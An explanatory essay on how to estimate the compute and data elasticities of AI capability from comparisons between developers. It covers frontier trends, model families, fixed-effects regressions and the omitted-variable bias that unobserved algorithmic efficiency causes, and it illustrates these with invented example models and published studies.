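# Estimating how AI capability scales with compute and data from comparisons between developers

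## What is being estimated, and from which comparisons

The compute elasticity of AI capability is how much a model's capability rises when its developer uses more computation for training and keeps the rest of the method the same. The data elasticity is the corresponding rise from a larger body of training data. Forecasters want both numbers because much of the recent growth in capability came with very fast growth in computation, which may not last. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects figures on AI development, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. On Epoch AI's reading, OpenAI's internal forecast of its data-centre capacity could mean that the company's total computing power grows 2.5 times a year to the end of 2027, down from 3 times a year from 2023 to 2025.

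So the forecaster asks how much slower capability would grow if compute growth halved on a logarithmic scale. For example, growth by a factor of 5 a year is 0.7 orders of magnitude, and half of that is 0.35, or a factor of about 2.2 a year.

Researchers disagree about how much a slowdown in compute growth would slow AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper on the "time horizon" (the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate), predicts that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a larger effect, in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. In their model, algorithmic progress depends on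 experimental compute, so a compute slowdown slows capability growth both directly and through slower algorithmic progress. To choose between these predictions, a forecaster needs to know, among other things, how compute affects capability when algorithms are held fixed. Nobody observes this effect directly at the frontier, because compute and algorithms have improved together there.

### Compute, algorithms and the working model

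A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, the words and word fragments of its training text. Training compute is the number of floating point operations (FLOP), meaning elementary additions and multiplications, that it takes to train the final version of a system, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines it. The experiments and abandoned runs that came before do not count. For most language models a simple product comes close enough:

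training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 10 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because nobody can count it directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new training recipe matches an old model's score with a quarter of the compute, efficiency has quadrupled. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, likewise measured progress by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* uses "software progress" instead, because better training data reduces the compute needed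 just as a better architecture does.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With a training recipe four times as efficient as the old one, a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP performs as well as one trained on 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the old recipe. The measure works less well for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The small model looks very efficient because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

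With C for training compute, A for algorithmic efficiency and y for the capability score, the working model is

y = γ(ln C + ln A)

where ln is the natural logarithm and γ (gamma) is the compute elasticity. Whitfill and colleagues arrive at this form, with an added constant, by assuming that capability depends on C and A only through their product and that its elasticity stays constant. The constant only sets where the scale has its zero, so it can go. The same γ stands in front of both terms because doubling A and doubling C have, by assumption, the same effect.

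That assumption could fail. Some innovations may help large training runs more than small ones, in which case better algorithms would change γ as well as A. If γ is constant, capability grows each year by γ times the sum of the growth in ln C and the growth in ln A. Halving compute growth then halves the compute part, and might also reduce the algorithm part if research slows for lack of compute.

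### The units of capability

Unlike compute, which is measured in FLOP for every developer, capability has no natural unit. Researchers build y from test results and have to choose its scale, and the size of γ depends on that choice.

The percentage of correct answers makes a poor scale, since it runs out of room at 100. A common substitute is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the log-odds of scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, after correcting for lucky guesses. They state their compute coefficient as 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. The working model uses natural logarithms, whose unit step is an e-fold, a multiplication by 2.718. A tenfold increase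 contains ln 10 = 2.303 such steps, so

γ = 0.79 / 2.303 ≈ 0.34 log-odds per e-fold of compute.

The slope would be 0.24 per doubling. All three figures describe the same slope, and a reader who mixes up the bases will be wrong by a factor of more than two. An increase of 0.79 log-odds would raise a model's score from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts many of them on one scale, with a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and

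log-odds of the score = slope × (capability − difficulty).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. For the same models and compute, measuring capability in log-odds on ARC-AGI would therefore give a γ more than two and a half times as large as measuring it in log-odds on WeirdML.

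The ECI's unit is also a convention. Ho and colleagues point out that their equations fit the data equally well if one multiplies all capabilities and difficulties by a common factor and divides the slopes by it, or adds the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models scored 1.81 and 2.65 in the original paper, so a gap of 0.84 became a gap of 20, and any γ would grow by a factor of roughly 24. Epoch AI therefore calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves in its *FAQ* and recommends comparing differences.

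An elasticity is, strictly, the percentage change in an output for a one-percent change in an input. The term fits here if y is the logarithm of some underlying capability. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI, and note that the size of their compute elasticity depends on that choice.

Expressing an advantage as a multiple of compute keeps it from depending on how the score is scaled. If one recipe beats another by 6 points at equal compute, and tenfold compute adds 10 points, the advantage equals 10^(6/10), or about 4 times the compute. Stretching the scale would multiply both point values by the same number, so the result would not change. This multiple is called a compute factor, and it allows comparisons between studies that use different scores.

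### Six invented models

Two imaginary developers, Alder and Birch, illustrate the comparisons that researchers can make. In this example, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds exactly 10 points to the score, so γ is 10/2.303, or 4.34 points per e-fold. The score is zero at an effective compute of 10²⁰ FLOP. The analyst sees every column except algorithmic efficiency.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic efficiency (unseen) | Score |
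|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch-1 | 2023 | 10²³ | 1 | 30 |
| Alder-1 | 2023 | 10²⁴ | 4 | 46 |
| Birch-2 Small | 2025 | 10²³ | 10 | 40 |
| Birch-2 Large | 2025 | 10²⁵ | 10 | 60 |
| Alder-2 Small | 2025 | 10²⁴ | 40 | 56 |
| Alder-2 Large | 2025 | 10²⁶ | 40 | 76 |

One comparison is the frontier time series, which follows the best model at each date. A real example is Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, which includes GPT-4 (March 2023, ECI 126) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026, ECI 162). In the table, the frontier moves from Alder-1 to Alder-2 Large. Compute rises a hundredfold and the score rises by 30 points, which looks like 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. Only 10 of those 15 points come from compute, and the other 5 come from better algorithms.

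A cross-section instead compares developers at a single date, so general progress in the field cannot distort the comparison. In 2025, Alder's large model used ten times the compute of Birch's and scored 16 points more. But 16 points is even further from the true effect of the extra compute, because Alder also has the better recipe.

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trains with nearly the same recipe and data, so comparing models within a family removes that difference. Alder-2 Large beats Alder-2 Small by 20 points with a hundred times the compute, which gives the correct slope of 10 points per tenfold increase. Birch's pair gives the same slope. This is why Ho and colleagues estimate the slope within families in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, and why Whitfill and colleagues use the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In real families, the recipe usually varies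 more between sizes, which can bias the slope. If Alder had used a recipe twice as efficient for its large model only, that model would have scored 79 and the slope within the family would have been 11.5.

### Regression, fixed effects and the missing column

Picking pairs by hand wastes data, whereas regression uses all the models at once. It finds the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points, and the slope of that line is the estimate. The slope is 11.2 points per tenfold increase in compute for the four models from 2025, and 13.3 for all six models.

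A developer fixed effect gives each developer its own intercept but keeps a common slope. The intercept absorbs any efficiency advantage a developer has across all its models, so that advantage no longer affects the slope. For the four 2025 models, the slope then drops to 10, and Alder's line is 6 points above Birch's, which corresponds to the compute factor of 4 in the table. Adding the 2023 models back raises the slope to 12.5, because both developers improved and used more compute over the two years. Adding a separate intercept for each year returns the slope to 10. Mertens and colleagues estimate a regression of this form, with effects for developers and release periods.

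Fixed effects work in this example because Alder's lead is fourfold in both years and each family uses one recipe. They remove only a constant advantage, so they would not remove the extra efficiency of a large model that had received special treatment.

The simpler regressions had omitted-variable bias, which is the error in an estimated effect when an unmeasured cause of the outcome is correlated with the measured one. Alder had both more compute and better algorithms than Birch, so the slope on compute included some of the effect of the algorithms. The error can also run the other way. If Birch had the fourfold advantage instead, the two large models would score 70 for Alder and 66 for Birch. Ten times the compute would then appear to add 4 points, well under half the true effect. Whitfill (2025) raised this objection to the estimates of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Note on Selection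 Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. An exact formula gives the size of the bias, which depends on how closely efficiency follows compute.

Collecting more models does not necessarily help, because the problem may be one of identification, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions do not determine a single value of the quantity. The two frontier models differ by 30 points and a hundredfold in compute. That gain fits a slope of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute with no algorithmic progress, a slope of 10 with a tenfold improvement in algorithms, or a slope of 5 with a ten-thousandfold improvement. If compute grew only tenfold over the next two years and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the gain would be 15, 20 or 25 points respectively. More frontier models on the same trend would not distinguish between the three explanations. The post in *Gradient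 Updates* gives a real example: data on existing models do not show what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled up GPT-4 tenfold with the techniques of its day.

### Why data needs an elasticity of its own

Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer can raise it tenfold with a bigger model, more text or some of each. These options may affect capability differently. Whitfill and colleagues note that the Llama 3 models, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all used the same pre-training corpus. Compute rises about fiftyfold from the smallest to the largest while the amount of data stays the same, so a slope fitted to that family cannot show the effect of more text.

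The data elasticity is the response of capability to the amount of training data, with parameters and algorithms held fixed. It is the elasticity that matters to someone who expects good training text to run short before chips do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give data an elasticity separate from that of training compute. Data and compute are not independent, since training on each extra token also takes compute.

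## Frontier trends over time: why they cannot separate compute from algorithms

The capability and training compute of the leading models have both grown at fairly steady rates for years, and Epoch AI publishes estimates of each. Dividing the growth rate of capability by that of compute gives the compute elasticity only if algorithms did not improve over the same period.

Suppose that at the frontier ln C rises by g_C each year and ln A by g_A. In the working model, capability then rises each year by

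γ(g_C + g_A)

An analyst can measure this total and can measure g_C, which leaves one equation with two unknowns, γ and g_A. A regression of capability on compute alone does not get around this. At the frontier, ln C takes 1/g_C years to rise by one unit, and capability rises by γ(g_C + g_A)/g_C in that time. The slope is therefore

γ(1 + g_A/g_C)

If algorithms improve as fast as compute grows, the slope of the frontier trend is twice the true elasticity. The ratio g_A/g_C is one half on Alder's invented frontier, so the slope is 15 points per tenfold increase in compute instead of 10.

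Adding the date to the regression as a proxy for algorithmic progress does not separate the two effects if compute grows along an exact exponential trend. In that case ln C is a linear function of the date, so the two variables are collinear, and the regression can give the same predictions with a higher coefficient on compute and a lower one on the date.

### One trend, many explanations

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the ECI has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommends a growth figure of 4 to 5 times a year for training compute. With the midpoint of 4.5, g_C is ln 4.5, or 1.50, and each value of γ requires g_A = 15/γ − 1.50. The table lists some pairs of γ and g_A that fit equally well, calculated from these inputs rather than taken from published estimates. The last column uses the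 newer figures on Epoch AI's dashboard, 14 points and 5 times a year.

| γ (ECI points per e-fold of compute) | Points per tenfold compute | Algorithmic progress per year (15 points, 4.5×) | Algorithmic progress per year (14 points, 5×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 1× (none) | 0.8× (algorithms get worse) |
| 6.5 | 15 | 2.2× | 1.7× |
| 5 | 11.5 | 4.5× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 6.9 | 33× | 21× |

The rows lead to different forecasts. With the older inputs, if the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the ECI would gain about 7.5 points a year with γ = 10 but 12.7 with γ = 3.

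Measuring compute more precisely would not separate its effect from that of algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows by a factor of 4 to 6 a year (90% interval). At 14 ECI points a year, this puts the largest possible γ, which assumes no algorithmic progress, between 7.8 and 10.1. A more precise growth rate would narrow that range but would not rule out smaller values of γ.

A change in the trend could narrow the range of γ, but would still leave it wide. According to Epoch AI, the ECI grew by only about 8 points a year before April 2024. If compute grew 4.5 times a year both before and after that date and γ stayed the same, γ could be at most 8/1.50, or 5.3, because a higher value would mean algorithms were getting worse in the earlier period. That would rule out the first two rows. Algorithmic progress could still have sped up from 1.1 to 4.5 times a year (with γ = 5) or from 3.2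 to 33 times a year (with γ = 3).

Even this bound is shaky. Epoch AI warns that ECI values from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and a constant γ is hard to defend across this break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a speed-up in three of four capability measures and links it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning in training, and to have models use more computation when answering, within the same few months. Training compute excludes the computation a model uses to answer, so any gain from it counts as algorithmic progress in the working model.

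### Algorithmic progress as a function of the calendar

The best-known attempt to separate the two causes is older than the ECI. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues collected results for language models published between 2012 and 2023 on three standard collections of text, and 231 of the models came with enough information to use. The measure was the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token. They started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

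L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Ho and colleagues modified this law by replacing N and D with effective amounts, N × exp(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A newer model thus performs like an older one with more parameters or more text. In the modified law, efficiency depends only on the year of publication and grows at a constant exponential rate.

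After comparing around 90 versions of this model, Ho and colleagues concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months. As a yearly factor, the central estimate is 2.8, and the interval runs from about 1.5 to 64. These figures cover an earlier period than the table above, but the interval is wide enough to include every row with any algorithmic progress. Extrapolating the central rate from 2014 to 2023 gave a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, compared with roughly a millionfold increase in physical compute. They cautioned that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

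Data from frontier models alone could not have produced even this estimate. Ho and colleagues used models from about 200 papers, spanning more than eight orders of magnitude of training compute, and small and large models often appeared at similar dates. The main analysis included up to three models per paper, which could have very different parameter counts. These differences in size help to estimate α and β. Ho and colleagues treat the improvement over time that size and data do not explain as algorithmic progress.

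So the method relies on cross-sections and model families, and it must assume that models published at the same date are equally efficient apart from random error. Whitfill disputes this because developers choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are. Errors in the exponents also affect the estimated rate of progress, which is the yearly coefficient divided by the exponent. For data, the main fit gives loss a yearly coefficient of 0.038 and an exponent of 0.030 on the number of tokens, so effective data doubles every 6.6 months. If the true exponent were 0.060 and the yearly coefficient the same, it would double every 13 months.

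Collinearity also remained a problem, because developers introduced algorithmic improvements and larger scale at the same time. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the two contributions hard to separate. It was also hard to separate algorithmic progress in the use of parameters from progress in the use of data. When they refitted the model to random resamples of the dataset, a higher estimated rate for one tended to come with a lower rate for the other. The sum of the two yearly coefficients was positive in about 95% of the resamples, but neither coefficient was well determined alone.

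The smooth trend is a further simplification. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, improved performance as much as a 9.6-fold increase in compute would have (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), which equals nearly two years of average progress in one step. Compute also grew unusually fast around 2018 and 2019, so a model that assumes smooth progress may attribute some of the transformer's effect to compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing compute budgets, rather than the passage of time, may account for most of the measured progress in algorithms.

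### Subtracting a compute effect from a time effect

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used a simpler method to estimate the split between compute and algorithms. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers carried out professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models, assigned at random. The outcome was the logarithm of the time they took.

Merali first regressed it on model release date and found a fall of 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year. A separate regression on training compute gave a fall of 0.0608 per tenfold increase. Compute had grown about sixfold a year, or 0.79 orders of magnitude, so Merali put its contribution at 0.048 a year. Merali attributed the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress, for a split of 56% compute and 44% algorithms.

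A reader objected to this in a comment on *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a summary of the study on the forum LessWrong. The reader argued that, because of omitted-variable bias, the compute effect already contains some of the software gains, so subtracting it understates the share due to algorithms. By February 2026, Merali had answered a question there about a different figure but had not replied to this objection.

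The objection is correct, and the bias is more than modest. The slope from regressing on compute alone is γ(1 + g_A/g_C). Multiplying it by the growth of compute gives γ(g_C + g_A), which is the entire yearly gain. If all 13 models had been exactly on trend, subtracting this from the yearly gain would have left nothing for algorithms, however fast they had improved. The remaining 0.035 must therefore come from models off the trend, noise, or differences between the two regressions.

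Importantly, the regression on release dates includes the people who worked without AI, while the regression on compute leaves them out. Merali assigned these people month zero, the month of ChatGPT's launch. The 0.083 may therefore include part of the benefit of having any AI at all, not just progress from one model to the next.

The estimated compute effect is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.0593, about as large as the estimate itself, so a conventional 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.18 in log time per tenfold compute to a rise of 0.06. Even if the total of 0.083 is exact, compute's share of it could be anything from well below zero to more than 160%. Merali notes that this uncertainty affects the split.

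Random assignment is a strength of the study because it makes the people who used different models comparable, but it does not separate compute from algorithms. The models still differed in both because their developers had decided how to train them. Merali says that the analysis also includes release date and compute in one regression, which would be a better approach, but none of the paper's 30 regression tables contains both variables. Such a regression would also have only 13 models from which to separate the effects of the two.

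### When a developer leaves the trend

A regression on both date and compute can estimate γ if compute sometimes departs from its trend. Those departures are the only source of information about γ, so they need to be large or numerous. If the correlation between ln C and the date is 0.95, the standard error of γ is 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, other things equal. At 0.99, it is 7.1 times as large.

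Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes earlier GPT releases as roughly two orders of magnitude larger than their predecessors, and estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. In 2025, OpenAI broke the pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year.

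If a more capable model used less compute, algorithmic efficiency must have risen, at least in the broad sense that includes better training data and longer reasoning. That is evidence against the first row of the table. Getting a number for γ takes a further assumption. Suppose that algorithms kept improving at their usual rate. Any shortfall in capability would then be due to the shortfall in compute, and

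γ = (points below the capability trend) / ln(trend compute / actual compute)

GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's earlier model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Growth of 14 points a year from there would reach about 151.6 by GPT-5's release, so GPT-5 fell about 1.6 points short. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-5 had a quarter of the compute that the trend called for. Then γ would be 1.6/1.39, or about 1.2 points per e-fold of compute. With an elasticity that small, algorithms would have to improve by a factor of tens of thousands every year to match the frontier's growth. The uncertainty in the scores is also as large as the shortfall. The 90% interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, and GPT-5 would be slightly above a trend that started from the lower end.

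The implausible result suggests that algorithms did not keep improving at their usual pace. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI used less compute because it focused on scaling post-training, the stages of training after the model's initial learning from a large body of text. This change probably both raised efficiency and lowered compute. A departure from the trend would be much more informative if its cause were unrelated to algorithms, such as a late delivery of chips.

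Unless we assume that algorithms improve steadily, more departures from the trend do not help separate compute from algorithms. Each new model adds one equation and one unknown, its own algorithmic efficiency, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

Whether GPT-5 departed from the trend depends on whether one counts only the final training run or all the compute used in development. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, because it projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It also expected GPT-6's final training run to use more compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make the departure brief.

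GPT-4.5 was a test of scaling, with about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4. The blogger tmychow judged in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that it scored at least as well as the extra compute would predict. But that prediction used a slope from Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4, so it should have benefited from better algorithms too. If it scored only as well as compute alone predicts, either those algorithms added little or the Llama slope is too steep for OpenAI's models.

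## How unobserved algorithm quality biases the estimates

Two models released in the same month can differ in algorithmic efficiency, and a date variable cannot pick up that difference. Unmeasured efficiency therefore has two parts:

ln A = g_A × t + u

Here t is the date in years, and g_A × t is progress that all developers share, for example through published methods and common software. The term u is how far a model's efficiency lies above or below the trend for its date. In the invented example, every recipe became ten times as efficient between 2023 and 2025, which is shared progress. Alder also kept a fourfold lead over Birch, which u captures.

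A regression that includes the date, or a separate intercept for each period, controls for the shared part of algorithm quality. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, took this approach with image-recognition models. They assumed that researchers draw on a common stock of knowledge at any time, because the field publishes most of its papers and code. Their outcome was each paper's improvement over an accepted baseline, so their elasticity is not comparable with γ. It hardly depended on the length of the period, at 0.150, 0.132 and 0.142 for periods of 6, 12 and 18 months. This suggests that shared progress within each period caused little bias, but u would remain even if the periods were one day long.

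The assumption that developers share the same knowledge is doubtful for commercial language models. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek uses compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers do, and that Microsoft uses it 60.5 times as efficiently. Such differences bias the estimate of γ if they are correlated with the amount of compute.

### Whitfill's argument step by step

Whitfill's note starts from the model of Ho and colleagues and adds a term for each model's own quality, so that Anthropic, xAI and a university group can have different algorithms in the same year. For data, the new assumption is

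effective data = D × exp(β′(Y − Y₀) + ε)

where D is again the number of training tokens, Y − Y₀ the years since a reference date and β′ the yearly rate of progress. The new term ε averages zero and has no correlation with the year, by definition. It plays the part of u.

Whitfill then simplifies the scaling law by supposing that models have unlimited parameters and that the irreducible loss (the E in the law) is zero. Only data and algorithms are left, and the loss L follows

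ln L = ln b − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

This is the data-generating process, the rule that Whitfill assumes produced the observations. A researcher who cannot see ε fits the same equation without its last term:

ln L = ln b − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

Whitfill's theorem describes the value that the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, approaches as the number of models grows. This value is below the true rate if developers with better algorithms use more data, and above it if they use less.

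The theorem needs four conditions. Datasets must have grown over time, more data must reduce the loss, algorithms must have improved, and the covariance of ln D with ε must be greater than minus the variance of ln D around its time trend. Whitfill considers the first three very mild. If the covariance is below that limit, the estimated β turns negative, so more data would appear to make models worse.

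The proof uses the fact that least squares leaves the residuals uncorrelated with every variable in the regression. This gives two equations, one for ln D and one for the year. Whitfill substitutes the true process into both and solves for the two estimated coefficients, which are both wrong unless the covariance is zero. Whitfill then divides one coefficient by the other and finds the sign of the error.

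### The formula for compute

The same algebra applies to the working model, with training compute in place of data and a rising capability score in place of a falling log loss. If the regression includes the date, the estimate approaches

estimated γ = γ(1 + c/s²)

where c is the covariance of ln C with u, and s² is the variance of ln C that is left after removing its time trend. The formula follows from what a regression slope is: the covariance of detrended compute with the score, divided by s². The score contains γ ln C, which contributes the true γ. It also contains γu, which contributes γc/s².

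The four invented models from 2025 provide a check. In logarithms to base 10, c is 0.15 and s² is 1.25, so c/s² is 0.12 (the base does not affect this ratio). The true slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute should then appear as 11.2, as it did in the regression on those models.

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is also wrong, in the opposite direction:

estimated g_A = (g_A + g_C)/(1 + c/s²) − g_C

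The regression still has to fit the yearly gain along the trend, γ(g_A + g_C). If it overestimates the slope on compute, it attributes too much of that gain to compute and too little to algorithms.

Suppose algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and compute grows by a factor of 4.5. Suppose also that u has a standard deviation of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.5 with detrended log compute. A model one standard deviation above average is then twice as efficient as the average model of its date. If s is 2, then c is 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.7 and c/s² is 0.175. The estimate of γ is 17.5% too high, and algorithms appear to improve by a factor of 2.0 a year instead of 3. If s is 0.7, c/s² is 0.5 and both estimates are further off.

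| Correlation of u with detrended log compute | Error in γ, s = 2 | Apparent progress per year, s = 2 | Error in γ, s = 0.7 | Apparent progress per year, s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 17.5% too high | 2.0× | 50% too high | 1.3× |
| 0 | none | 3× | none | 3× |
| −0.5 | 17.5% too low | 5.2× | 50% too low | 40× |

Unlike the errors in γ, the errors in progress are asymmetric. With a correlation of −0.5 and a narrow spread of compute, the regression estimates progress at 40× a year when the true rate is 3×.

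### Why narrow samples are worse

Because c is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, the bias can also be written as

c/s² = correlation × (standard deviation of u)/s

Halving the spread of compute thus doubles the bias if the other two quantities stay the same. In the invented example, keeping only the two large models of 2025 leaves c at 0.15 but cuts s² from 1.25 to 0.25, so the bias rises from 12% to 60% and the slope from 11.2 to 16.

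This is a problem for analysts who study only frontier models, because the leading models at a given date often have similar amounts of compute. Little variation in compute remains once the regression includes the date. At the correlation of 0.95 considered earlier, only 31% of the standard deviation of ln C remains. Controlling for shared progress can therefore magnify the bias from u.

Estimates are less biased when the sample covers a wide range of compute. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson acknowledged that large training runs may be better optimised than small ones, but expected little bias because compute in their data varied by more than four orders of magnitude. Their reasoning relies on a large s², and it is sound for the differences they had in mind, which were in how well researchers carry out a training run. Differences between whole training recipes are probably larger.

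The spreads that Mertens and colleagues report for language models are less reassuring. Models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.2 if log compute is normally distributed. Among major developers, after adjusting for compute, period and developer, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. If log efficiency is also normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 1.4, twice the figure in the worked example.

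With a correlation of 0.5, these two numbers would put γ about a third too high. This is only a rough guide. Some of the 41-fold gap must be noise in scores and compute figures, which would make the bias smaller. But the spread of 1,321 still includes the time trend and the differences between developers, and removing them would make s smaller and the bias larger.

### Which way the bias goes

Economists face the same problem when they estimate a production function, the relation between a firm's inputs and its output. A manager who knows that a factory is unusually productive will usually hire more workers for it. A statistician who cannot see this productivity then attributes its effect to the extra workers. Jacob Marschak and William Andrews examined this problem in 1944 and concluded that the model must include the firm's choice of inputs, because that choice and the firm's output depend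 on the same hidden productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that training compute does not explain. Economists measure productivity growth in the same way, as the part of output growth that labour and capital do not explain (the "Solow residual"). In both cases, an error in the estimated elasticity of an input causes an error in the residual.

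Like factory managers, developers have some idea of their productivity before they decide, and Whitfill suggests they get it from smaller experiments. The sign of c depends on how they use that knowledge.

Suppose that a model's value to its developer is proportional to (A × C)^θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and that compute has a fixed price. To maximise value minus cost, the developer chooses

ln C = constant + θ/(1 − θ) × ln A

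With θ = 0.5, a developer that is twice as efficient buys twice as much compute, so c is positive, as in the factory. A developer with good algorithms may also find it easier to raise money for chips. Whitfill adds that the firms with the largest datasets tend to have the best algorithms, because data engineering and algorithmic know-how improve together, which is another reason to expect a positive sign.

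But a developer may only want to stay ahead of its rivals. If that takes an effective compute of T, then

ln C = ln T − ln A

and twice the efficiency halves the compute. Whitfill's example is a race in which Anthropic can beat xAI with a modest amount of data because its algorithms are better. If Anthropic cares only about having the leading model, it has no reason to use more. In that case c is negative.

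Both motives could be present, even within one company, and c is their net effect. Whitfill does not commit to a sign. For frontier developers in recent years, a positive sign seems more plausible, since they have kept buying compute as their algorithms improved and do not behave as if a fixed lead were enough. Below the frontier, however, a developer with efficient algorithms may well prefer a small model that is cheap to run.

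Compute and measured efficiency can also be correlated when developers don't choose one based on the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that the gain from some innovations depends on the scale of training. If an innovation helps large runs more, the large models of a given date will look more efficient than the small ones, even when all developers use the same recipe. The resulting steeper slope is appropriate for forecasting what today's recipe would achieve with ten times the compute, because that forecast should include the larger gain, but it would be misleading for older recipes that lacked the innovation.

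The residuals cannot show the sign of c, because least squares makes them uncorrelated with compute whatever the true value of c. Mertens and colleagues compared their estimated developer effects with the average size of each developer's models. Developers with models ten times as large had compute factors 6.6 points lower, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because if the estimated γ is too high, the regression overpredicts the capability of models from developers with a lot of compute, and that alone makes those developers look inefficient.

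### How large the error was in simulations

To test how much selection could bias the estimates, Whitfill ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which generates artificial data from known values and checks whether the regression recovers them. The dataset sizes and years came from Ho and colleagues' data, and the losses were artificial. Whitfill set the true β at 0.37 and the true rate of progress at 45% a year, roughly half the rate Ho and colleagues had found. The hidden quality ε followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation equal to half the average cumulative progress in the sample. Whitfill varied the correlation between ε and ln D from −1 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations for each value.

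The regression estimated progress at only 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. As in the worked example, the overestimate is larger than the underestimate. Whitfill warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, since they depend heavily on the assumed variance of ε.

This section's formulas fit both results if c/s² was about plus or minus 0.25 and dataset sizes grew about 2.6-fold a year. The estimated data exponent, β, would then have been about 0.46 in one case and 0.28 in the other. So selection strong enough to double the apparent rate of progress would lower the estimate of β by only a quarter.

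### Does an exponent of 0.04 reveal a ninefold error?

The only empirical evidence in Whitfill's note is a large gap between two estimates of the data exponent β. Training experiments give about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04 from published models. Experimenters choose how much data each model gets and keep the algorithms the same, so selection cannot affect the experimental estimate. The rate of progress is β_year/β, so Whitfill suggests as a first pass that Ho and colleagues overstated it by a factor of about nine, but adds that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

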